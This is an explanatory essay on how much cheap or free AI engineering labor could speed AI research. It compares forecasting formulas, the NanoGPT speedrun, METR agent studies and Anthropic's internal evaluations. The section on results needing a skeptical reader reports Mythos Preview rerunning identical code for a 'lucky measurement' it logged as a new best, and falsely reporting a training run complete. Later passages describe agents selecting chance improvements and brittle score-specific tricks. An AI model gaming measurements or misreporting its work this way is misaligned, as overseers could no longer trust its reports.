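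A reader guessed that companies usually test a new algorithm with at least 1% of the final run's compute before relying on it. Greenblatt answered that if improvements never carried over to much larger models, almost nothing discovered so far would be relevant to future AI. Researchers do still use the Transformer and other ideas from much smaller models, but these are the ideas that survived, and people forgot many others that had looked just as good at small scale.

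### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to avoid the formula by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
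| Quality of staff | all at today's median | like today's companies after rapid hiring | all like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research. Its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so its 50 years are one calendar year. The chips seem 50 times slower to them, so the table lists a fiftieth as many.

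Greenblatt and Lifland think that SlowCorp would achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp does in a tenth of a year. They argue that if cutting labor this much makes a company at least ten times slower, a similar increase should make it at least ten times faster. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain should be able to explain why returns to labor happen to run out near the level of today's companies.

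They consider several possible explanations. Large teams get in each other's way, and AutomatedCorp's staff is 50 times larger while SlowCorp's is only five times smaller. People need time to get started, which makes a week awkwardly short, but 50 years may have similar advantages over one year. The best few researchers may matter more than all the others, in which case losing them would hurt SlowCorp more than extra geniuses would help AutomatedCorp.

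A company may also already have the right balance of people and chips. Similarly, a wheat farm with the right amount of water would lose most of its crop if it had a hundredth as much, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is like this, because compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without making labor useless.

A reader objected that compute grew over many years, so companies had time to adapt. Their methods suit today's ratio of labor to compute, and SlowCorp would fail mainly because it suddenly had 625,000 chips for each person and no good way to use them. If companies had always had so few people per chip, they would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated the search for good settings long ago. That version of SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how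 much.

The objection weakens the argument from symmetry, since part of SlowCorp's loss would come from the sudden change rather than the lack of labor. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but with so much labor it could reorganize quickly. AutomatedCorp should therefore gain less than SlowCorp's slowness suggests.

One form of the bottleneck view explains the asymmetry. It holds that more labor may help only until a company designs every experiment as well as possible, no matter how many chips it has. Greenblatt found this somewhat plausible, but it implies that if labor and compute kept growing together, additional labor would eventually stop helping. Davidson didn't find that so strange, because beyond some point it may be impossible to design a better experiment, and experiments a billionth the size of a frontier training run may teach researchers nothing.

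AutomatedCorp differs in judgment as well as engineering, as did the 300-person company that Newman's commenter imagined. A company that only gained free engineering would still have NormalCorp's 4,000 people, with the same judgment and more time, so Greenblatt and Lifland's tenfold gain doesn't apply to it.

A direct test would be more convincing than imaginary companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A doubling is probably too small to reveal much about σ. With equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. They also propose giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. An AI company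 could test free engineering fairly directly this way, by giving some teams ten times as many coding agents as others but the same number of chips.

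## Whether research judgment becomes the limit

A team with ten times as many coding agents but no more chips would soon have far more experiments ready than it could run, and somebody would have to choose which to run.

Suppose free engineering labor lets a company code 1,000 ideas in a year, 100 of which would improve its next model, but the company only has enough chips for 50 large trials. If it picks ideas at random, it finds about five improvements. If a researcher first throws out 540 of the 900 bad ideas, along with ten good ones by mistake, 450 ideas remain, 90 of them good. One trial in five then succeeds, so the same 50 trials find about ten improvements.

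The researcher has helped the company as much as doubling its chips would. This did not take brilliant judgment, since 360 bad ideas stayed on the list. Doubling the yield again would take someone who throws out 85% of the bad ideas while losing only ten good ones.

Before AI, programming might have limited the company to coding 60 ideas a year. If people coded ideas as they came up and six of the 60 were good, 50 random trials would again have found five improvements, and a perfect judge could have found only six. With 1,000 coded ideas to choose from, a perfect judge could find 50. The real difference is smaller, because a good judge would also have picked better ideas to code. But good judgment still helps more when there are more ideas to choose from, and once coding is no longer a limit, a company can't make up for poor choices by hiring more engineers.

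If engineering were free, the company could also use experiments to help choose ideas. It could test all 1,000 in tiny runs, each using 0.5% of the compute of a large trial. Together, the tiny runs would use as much compute as five large trials, leaving enough for 45. If they sorted ideas as well as the researcher did, the company would find nine improvements without using any judgment. If the researcher then sorted the ideas that passed, and the researcher's mistakes were unrelated to those of the tiny runs, the company would find about 16.

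The importance of research judgment depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. If an idea helps only at large scale, somebody has to argue for a large trial after small ones have shown no benefit.

### Results that need a skeptical reader

Judgment also matters after an experiment ends. If each of the 900 bad ideas has a one-in-twenty chance of looking like an improvement by luck, one round of testing produces 45 false successes on average. Cheaper engineering leads to more tests and therefore more false successes.

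Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which documents the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. After it had finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a better time. Its notes included the line "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement", and it recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. In another session, it reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target amount of training text for the amount already processed. The user noticed the error, but someone overseeing fifty such sessions might have missed it.

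In the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In the company's survey, staff reported that the model's weaknesses included taste, verifying results and managing an ambiguous task for a week.

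Outside testers saw much the same pattern. They gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth insight.

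These accounts suggest that in spring 2026 AI was speeding up the execution of research much more than the choice of what to do. But they are impressions from a few people, and Anthropic followed up on claims of success but not on cases where staff might have underrated the model. Rediscovering four of five insights on a task that the task's developers considered hard also goes well beyond routine execution.

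### How much progress comes from small steps

Anthropic argues that AI progress is mostly incremental, with ideas as important as the Transformer arriving years apart. If so, weak research judgment need not hold progress back much. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people who spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that sets the direction can each steer far more research than before. If that fraction is 5%, a researcher could work up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law, provided there are enough chips to run 20 times as many experiments.

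The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a way to check this because it has a record of every improvement. Contestants try to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

In April 2026, METR sorted the records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or tuning a setting, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together sped up training by a factor of 21. Deep ideas and breakthroughs sped it up by a further factor of only about 1.5. One record made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. These results seem to strongly support the incremental view.

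Much of the judgment behind the contest's progress came from researchers elsewhere, who had already sorted the good ideas from the bad. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. A frontier company can also borrow from other people's work, but not as much, since it has already adopted most of what is known to work.

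As the contestants caught up with published research, they had to invent more. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, but a third of the later ones did. Using an AI model, METR estimated that an original change took about eight times as much effort as a borrowed one for the same gain.

The speedrun times also don't measure how useful an idea is elsewhere. The one early invention was Muon, a method of updating a model's weights during training. Developers later used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2. Most of the shallow changes will never be useful outside the contest.

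In July, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants, who had set 25 of the records. Both said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. For one record, the contestant spent about 20 of 25 hours studying the model's behavior in search of a hypothesis, and hardly any writing code. If everything after the hypothesis had taken no time, the contestant would have finished 1.25 times as fast, far short of a 20-fold speedup. Two other records needed almost no new thinking and came mostly from tuning settings, which an agent could do overnight.

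So the share of research that consists of judgment varies greatly, even within one small contest. The 20 hours also included running trials and checking the output, which an agent could have helped with. The remark about compute doesn't apply to a frontier company. A full trial in the speedrun takes less than two minutes, so the contestants could test nearly any idea. At a company that can run only 50 large trials a year, ideas and chips can both be scarce.

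### The spending level at which agents fall behind

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a person. One agent found that the training code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but they looked much like a random selection of recent human ones. METR also didn't know how closely people had directed the agents or how many failed attempts came first, so the four successes are very weak evidence about the agents' judgment.

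For its July study, METR had six models work on the speedrun itself, starting from the contest's code from March 2026. Each model worked alone with 32 chips for up to five days, on a budget of up to about $10,000 that covered both running the model and the chips for its experiments.

METR then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. From the interviews and the AI estimates of effort, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

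Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. For $10,000, a person would be expected to gain about 4%, while the two best agents gained roughly 1.5% and 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had a horizon of zero. Their recorded improvements disappeared when METR reran the code, so the models had been selecting results that were better only by chance.

METR explains the pattern by comparing it to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but a person can reach higher. Once the low apples are gone, the agent can reach few others, so running it a second time doesn't give the same gain.

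The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, which rests on two people's memories and an AI model's guesses:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it may have underestimated the human effort, since it did not count the research behind the papers people read or the time they spent chatting about ideas. If so, agents stay competitive for longer. But the agents' gain of 1% to 1.5%, which is worth one or two typical human contributions, doesn't depend on that estimate.

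The agents' choice of experiments helps explain why they stopped there. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them, but those accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some of the others were brittle tricks that worked only for the exact target score. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads training data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought that work would be less useful for other models.

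Much of this fiddling relied on heavy use of chips. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, or some $7,000 to $9,000 out of $10,000. The two contestants had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, so a single agent used about as much compute as both of them together had needed for 25 records. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one contestant also had free chips from Google, earlier records were probably easier to find, and METR admits that its setup encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to so many chips. Even so, an agent that tries hundreds of variants of one idea is using compute where a person would stop and think. That is practical when a trial takes two minutes, but not when it takes a large part of a company's cluster.

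Later models would presumably do better, since the newest ones in the study kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, while the two oldest found none that held up. But the July study measured agents working alone, and if engineering were free, human researchers would have agents to direct. A person who supplied the hypotheses and left the tuning to an agent might well outperform either working alone. METR considers that comparison very informative but hard to organize, and has not run it for the speedrun.

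### Whether AI can choose the next step

If AI acquires good judgment as well, judgment will stop being a separate limit, and the assumption behind the thought experiment will no longer hold. Anthropic considers this quite possible. It notes that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles but became good at both, and that research taste might improve in the same way. It also acknowledges that more compute and data may be unable to produce good judgment.

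Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

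Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the 129 comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, about 17 more. The difference is probably larger than chance alone would produce, though not by much.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researchers went wrong, so a score of 51% does not mean that Claude had matched them. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time on all of a researcher's detours and 20% of the time on all other decisions, it would make the better choice more often than not only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours.

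The results are more encouraging for a researcher who can ask Claude for a second opinion and ignore it. They would gain whenever Claude had the better idea, but only if they could recognize it as better without the hindsight that the judge in this test had. The decisions were also small. Working out what to check next when a run crashes is close to debugging, and being good at it doesn't establish that a model can decide which project should get a month of the company's chips.

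Another experiment gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic assigned a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's performance by itself, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

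Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

This is a striking result, and the agents clearly supplied some judgment of their own. But they worked about ten times as long as the two people, who put in roughly 80 hours between them over a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

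The scoring rules probably matter most. When a computer can grade every attempt, a team of agents can try many approaches and keep the best one, as in the tiny runs. The agents need judgment only to the extent that they can't try everything. The failure to transfer cleanly is consistent with this explanation, since a method selected for its score in one setting may owe part of that score to the setting. Deciding which small result deserves a large trial involves the same problem, and here people still had to find out afterwards whether the result held up elsewhere.

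### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, using an R&D automation index. The index uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI does the work entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. One Claude examined how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude then assigned the level.

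By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

The index rose very fast, from under 1% to 26% in half a year. Because it counts work that crosses a threshold, a modest improvement in the model could have caused a large rise if many kinds of tasks were just below the threshold in February. Using Claude both to investigate and to grade the tasks could also bias the result, especially if Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measurements like this one.

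The index also combines engineering and research, so Claude could lead 26% of the total by leading much of the coding and almost none of the decisions about what to study. The definition of AL4 allows this because a person still gives the high-level instructions and supervises the result. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research in this sense while human judgment still limited how fast the research went.

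Anthropic's view of whether its models can substitute for its research staff has changed less than the index. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, the company still concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers.

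## From faster engineering to faster AI progress

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that AI would improve only about 1.2 times as fast if an AI company's research engineers worked twice as fast, and only about 1.5 times as fast if they worked four times as fast.

### Greenblatt's three steps

The calculation turns an engineering speedup into researcher uplift, then into an R&D speedup, and finally into an overall speedup:

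researcher uplift = (engineering speedup)^0.7

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.6

overall speedup = w × (R&D speedup) + (1 − w)

The first exponent is below 1 because engineering is most, but not all, of the labor in AI research. The second is below 1 because research also needs experiment compute. In the last line, w is the share of AI progress that comes from software. The rest comes from growth in training compute, which continues at its usual pace. Greenblatt's best guess for w was 55%, and 65% was a generous figure.

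If engineers work 4 times as fast, researcher uplift is 4^0.7, or 2.6. The R&D speedup is then 2.6^0.6, or 1.8. With w at 65%, the overall speedup is 0.65 × 1.8 + 0.35, or 1.5.

| Engineering speedup | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup | Overall, w = 55% | Overall, w = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 18 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

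Greenblatt considered the exponents generous as well, and with less generous ones guessed 1.15 for a doubling of engineering speed.

The formula has no ceiling, so it can't be applied to engineering that takes no time. Greenblatt recommended it only for moderate speedups, because scientists' time would eventually become the limit. It is already less reliable for the last row, which represents a superhuman coder. Greenblatt gave the R&D speedup for that row as 5.5 and used its closeness to AI 2027's figure of 5 as a check on the exponents, so the two figures don't independently support each other.

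Greenblatt himself expected a lower figure. He thought a superhuman coder's engineering alone would make R&D about 3.5 times as fast, and that its help with other research work would bring the total closer to 5. The 3.5 figure is more relevant to free engineering, which leaves judgment unchanged, and it implies an overall speedup of 2.4 to 2.6 times.

### Labor against compute

Greenblatt's 2026 version, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, starts from researcher uplift and includes compute explicitly:

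R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose people and experiment compute both became twice as productive should progress twice as fast. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an R&D speedup of about 2.15. Greenblatt now credits software with two thirds of AI progress, which makes the overall speedup 1.75.

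By this formula, doubling the pace of R&D takes an uplift of about 3.5. Doubling the overall pace takes about 5.3, because R&D has to go 2.5 times as fast to make up for the part of progress that engineers don't affect. Greenblatt finds exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they give very different answers:

| Exponent on labor | R&D speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that doubles R&D | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
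|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic expected the requirement to be much higher, estimating that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the 4 that its staff had reported. Greenblatt's formula turns an uplift of 40 into an overall speedup of 5.4. The exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25 for 40 to produce only a doubling. Greenblatt suspected that the 4 in the survey was mostly an impression and did not correspond to any exact definition of uplift.

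Little evidence supports any of these exponents. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, which implies an exponent of 0.78 on labor. Frontier research needs more chips than most safety research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, which implies an exponent of 0.6. That is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, but only after the adjustment, which was also a guess.

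Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different units. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, gives labor only 12% to 35% of the combined weight. But it treats automation as adding people, whereas Greenblatt's formula treats it as speeding up the people a company already has. Extra people help less, since they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecast that replaced AI 2027's, making coders twice as fast has about the same effect as having four times as many. At that rate, Greenblatt's 0.55 becomes about 0.28, which is inside METR's range.

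At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so even free engineering labor would add nothing. This assumption, which the paper adopts partly because it simplifies the mathematics, is not a measurement of what labor contributes.

Experiment compute is also growing quickly, which makes AI's contribution hard to see from the outside. Kwa notes that compute roughly triples every year, enough to raise research input about 1.6-fold with no help from AI. If compute grew eightfold while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as high, but AI would account for only a factor of 2.

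### How AI 2027 arrived at five

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not use an exponent. They listed what a company could do with a hundredfold coding speedup and guessed how much each change would speed up research:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most valuable project | 1.5–3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2–2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 |
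| Copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots | 0.8–1 |
| Combined | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4–10) |

Moving compute between teams has the largest effect. Suppose five teams each get a fifth of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that giving the best team all of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would do little important work while the team wrote code. If writing code took no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and it might go five times as fast.

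But the other four teams would get nothing, so the company gains only if the best project is much more valuable than the rest. If all five are equally valuable, there is no gain. The best project must have been producing 30% of the value for the gain to be 1.5, and 60% for it to be 3. Picking the best project also takes judgment. Without this factor, the combined estimate falls from 5.8 to about 2.8.

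Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded 5.8 down to 5, although including help with choosing experiments would have raised the number. Another result suggested a lower number. When they extended the list to a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, while two other methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25 for that researcher.

Estimates made by multiplying separate gains seem to run high in general. In Forethought's interviews, multiplying the answers about particular savings gave a geometric mean of 14, but the direct answers about the total speedup had a mean of only 5. If the superhuman coder list overshoots by the same proportion, on a logarithmic scale, as the superhuman researcher list, 5.8 shrinks to about 2.6. This correction is crude, but it is a reason to treat 5 as optimistic.

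The AI Futures Project has since stopped using this list. Its newer model includes experiment compute as a separate input and predicts smaller R&D speedups before coding is fully automated. Its main milestone is now the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be as fast or cheap as a superhuman coder. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speedup at that milestone was 20x, while the full model's median was 32x. Greenblatt's 2025 formula converts a 20x coding speedup into a 3.5x R&D speedup, the same as Greenblatt expects from a superhuman coder's engineering.

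The newer model also has a parameter for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor, which is nearly the same as the thought experiment of free engineering. The project's 90% interval for this parameter is 2 to 201, which is wide enough to include almost everyone's estimate in this debate.

### Full automation is a different scenario

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how much software progress would speed up if AI took over all of AI research, including choosing experiments. They assume the same labor as in Forethought's interviews, 30 AI systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, but hold all compute fixed. Their median estimate is that software progress would initially be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32.

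One of their calculations resembles Greenblatt's, with an exponent of 0.5 on labor. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds less because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. They represent this with a further exponent of 0.6, which gives a gain of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Multiplying the two gains gives about 15.

Their other methods gave 10, 21 and 28, but these estimates aren't all independent. The 10 and the 28 come from the same five interviews, and the 21 comes from AI 2027's figures for working with less compute. They chose a median below all four numbers partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easy improvements by the time full automation arrived.

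Davidson and Houlden think their AI is probably closer in ability to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman researcher, since its research judgment only matches that of the staff it replaces. But the 8 and the 5 are estimates of different things, because the 8 includes the 900-fold increase in thinking about what to try. It is better read as a rough upper limit on what free engineering could do if they are right about compute.

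### Free engineering, calculated twice

Suppose first that coding takes up half of a researcher's time and that more coding cannot substitute for any of the other work. By Amdahl's law, each researcher would get twice as much done if coding took no time. With Greenblatt's 2026 exponent of 0.55, R&D would then go 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If software accounts for 55% to 65% of progress, AI as a whole would improve about 1.25 to 1.3 times as fast.

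If we instead use AI 2027's R&D speedup of 5 and software accounts for 65% of progress, the overall speedup is 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 = 3.6. If software accounts for 55%, it is 3.2.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that researchers can at most double their output. Raising the exponent on labor from 0.55 to 0.7 in the first calculation increases the overall speedup only from 1.3 to 1.4. Even if labor were the only input to research and software the only source of progress, the speedup would be 2. But replacing the limit of 2 with the uplift of 18 from Greenblatt's 2025 formula, and changing nothing else, increases the overall speedup from 1.3 to 3.5.

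The limit is so influential because it depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between engineering and the rest of a researcher's work. In Kwa's model, researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. If coding was half the job and engineering now takes no time, the uplift is 2^(1/(1 − σ)). The table shows the result of applying the remaining steps to that uplift.

| σ | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup | Overall, w = 55% | Overall, w = 65% |
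|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Greenblatt's expected figure of 3.5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, and AI 2027's figure of 5 corresponds to about 0.76. In all these cases, engineering and other research work are complements, so people can agree that judgment limits research and still reach results that differ by a factor of three. The last row should carry less weight because Greenblatt trusts the exponents only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

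The result of the first calculation is probably too low. Kwa's central estimate of present-day uplift from coding agents is 2.5, which would be impossible if free engineering could only double a researcher's output. Kwa's estimate may be too high, and Rush's discounts would bring it down to 1.6. Alternatively, coding may have been more than half the job. If it was two thirds, the limit rises to 3 and the overall speedup to about 1.5.

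It also treats engineering only as a way to save researchers' time, although better code gets more out of the chips too. If free engineering made each chip-hour twice as useful, the R&D speedup would rise from 1.46 to 2 and the overall speedup to about 1.6. Some of that gain may be counted twice, because Greenblatt's exponent on labor may already include compute savings. To reach AI 2027's R&D speedup of 5 this way, with researchers limited to twice their output, each chip-hour would have to become about 15 times as useful. A gain that large seems hard to get from debugging and optimization, though less so if much smaller experiments turn out to be informative.

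### How much of progress is software

The value of w has little effect on the first calculation but matters a good deal in the second. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, all around 3 to 4 times a year. The compute behind leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so each one's share of progress is its share of the logarithm of effective compute. Software's share is therefore between 41% and 50%. Using Epoch AI's guess that software improves 10 times a year, the share would be about 60%.

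Greenblatt's 55% to 65% therefore requires faster software progress than those three estimates show. At 41%, the first calculation still gives an overall speedup of about 1.2, but the second gives 2.6 instead of 3.6.

### The estimates side by side

The overall speedups below assume that training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. A dash means that the source gives no such figure.

| Estimate | What changes | What stays fixed | R&D speedup | Overall speedup |
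|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Any research labor | Experiment compute | 1, by assumption | – |
| First calculation | Engineering becomes free | Other research work, experiment compute | 1.46 | 1.25–1.3 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Engineering 2× as fast | Experiment compute | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Engineering 4× as fast | Experiment compute | 1.8 | 1.5 |
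| Greenblatt, 2025 | Engineering 60× as fast | Experiment compute | 5.5 | – |
| Greenblatt's expectation, 2025 | Engineering by a superhuman coder | Other research work, experiment compute | 3.5 | 2.4–2.6, converted |
| Kwa | Researcher uplift of 2.83 | Experiment compute | 1.77 | – |
| Redwood Research | Researcher uplift of 4 | Experiment compute | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | All compute, most judgment | 5 | 3.2–3.6, converted |
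| Forethought | Full automation, 900× the labor | All compute | 8 (2–32) | – |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | All compute | 25 | – |

The starting points also differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company that has a superhuman coder with one that uses no AI from after 2024, and some of that gain has already happened. If researcher uplift is now 2.5, R&D is about 1.65 times as fast as it would be without AI, so R&D five times as fast as without AI would be only about three times today's pace.

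### How long a speedup would last

All these numbers describe the pace just after the change. A company that progresses faster reaches the harder problems sooner, and the AI Futures Project found that its AI 2027 timelines model had not properly accounted for this. In that model, a permanent doubling of research effort doubled the rate of software progress forever.

METR's simpler model includes the usual correction for diminishing returns. The growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to R/S^β, where R is research effort, S is the efficiency reached so far, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1 and assumes efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026.

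Free engineering would raise R once, by a factor equal to the R&D speedup. Progress would jump, then gradually slow to its old rate, provided that chips and staff kept growing just fast enough to sustain that rate. The company would remain ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by a factor of the R&D speedup raised to the power 1/β. With METR's numbers, an R&D speedup of 1.46 would eventually give a lead of roughly three to nine months, and a speedup of 5 would give a lead of one to 3.3 years.

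Better AI could prevent this slowdown by raising research effort again. Davidson and Houlden think software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating at first after full automation, because each improvement in AI adds to the labor that produces the next one. Free engineering alone has no such feedback, because a better model can't make it any cheaper. Any further acceleration would have to come from better judgment or from needing less compute to test an idea.

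## Whether AI progress has sped up as engineering became cheap

Engineering at the leading AI companies became much cheaper during 2025 and 2026. If engineering labor had been limiting progress, models should have started to improve faster, and at Anthropic they did. It is harder to tell how much of the speedup came from cheaper engineering, because Anthropic also bought more chips, hired more people and got models with better research judgment in the same months.

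### Estimates before November 2026

In late 2024, four researchers at frontier AI companies estimated the speedup from AI at 1.1 to 1.2 times. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from no gain, because such estimates can be off by much more. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5.

In April 2026, Anthropic still put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling, in a passage from its Mythos Preview documentation that Kwa quotes. That month, in the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that the researcher uplift was about 1.55. By Greenblatt's formulas, that gives an R&D speedup of 1.27 and an overall speedup of 1.18. The overall speedup is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

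METR doubted that Anthropic's evidence could support such firm statements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration among the evidence that Anthropic kept private.

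By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this than before, because models now scored so high on its most concrete tests that those tests could no longer measure improvement.

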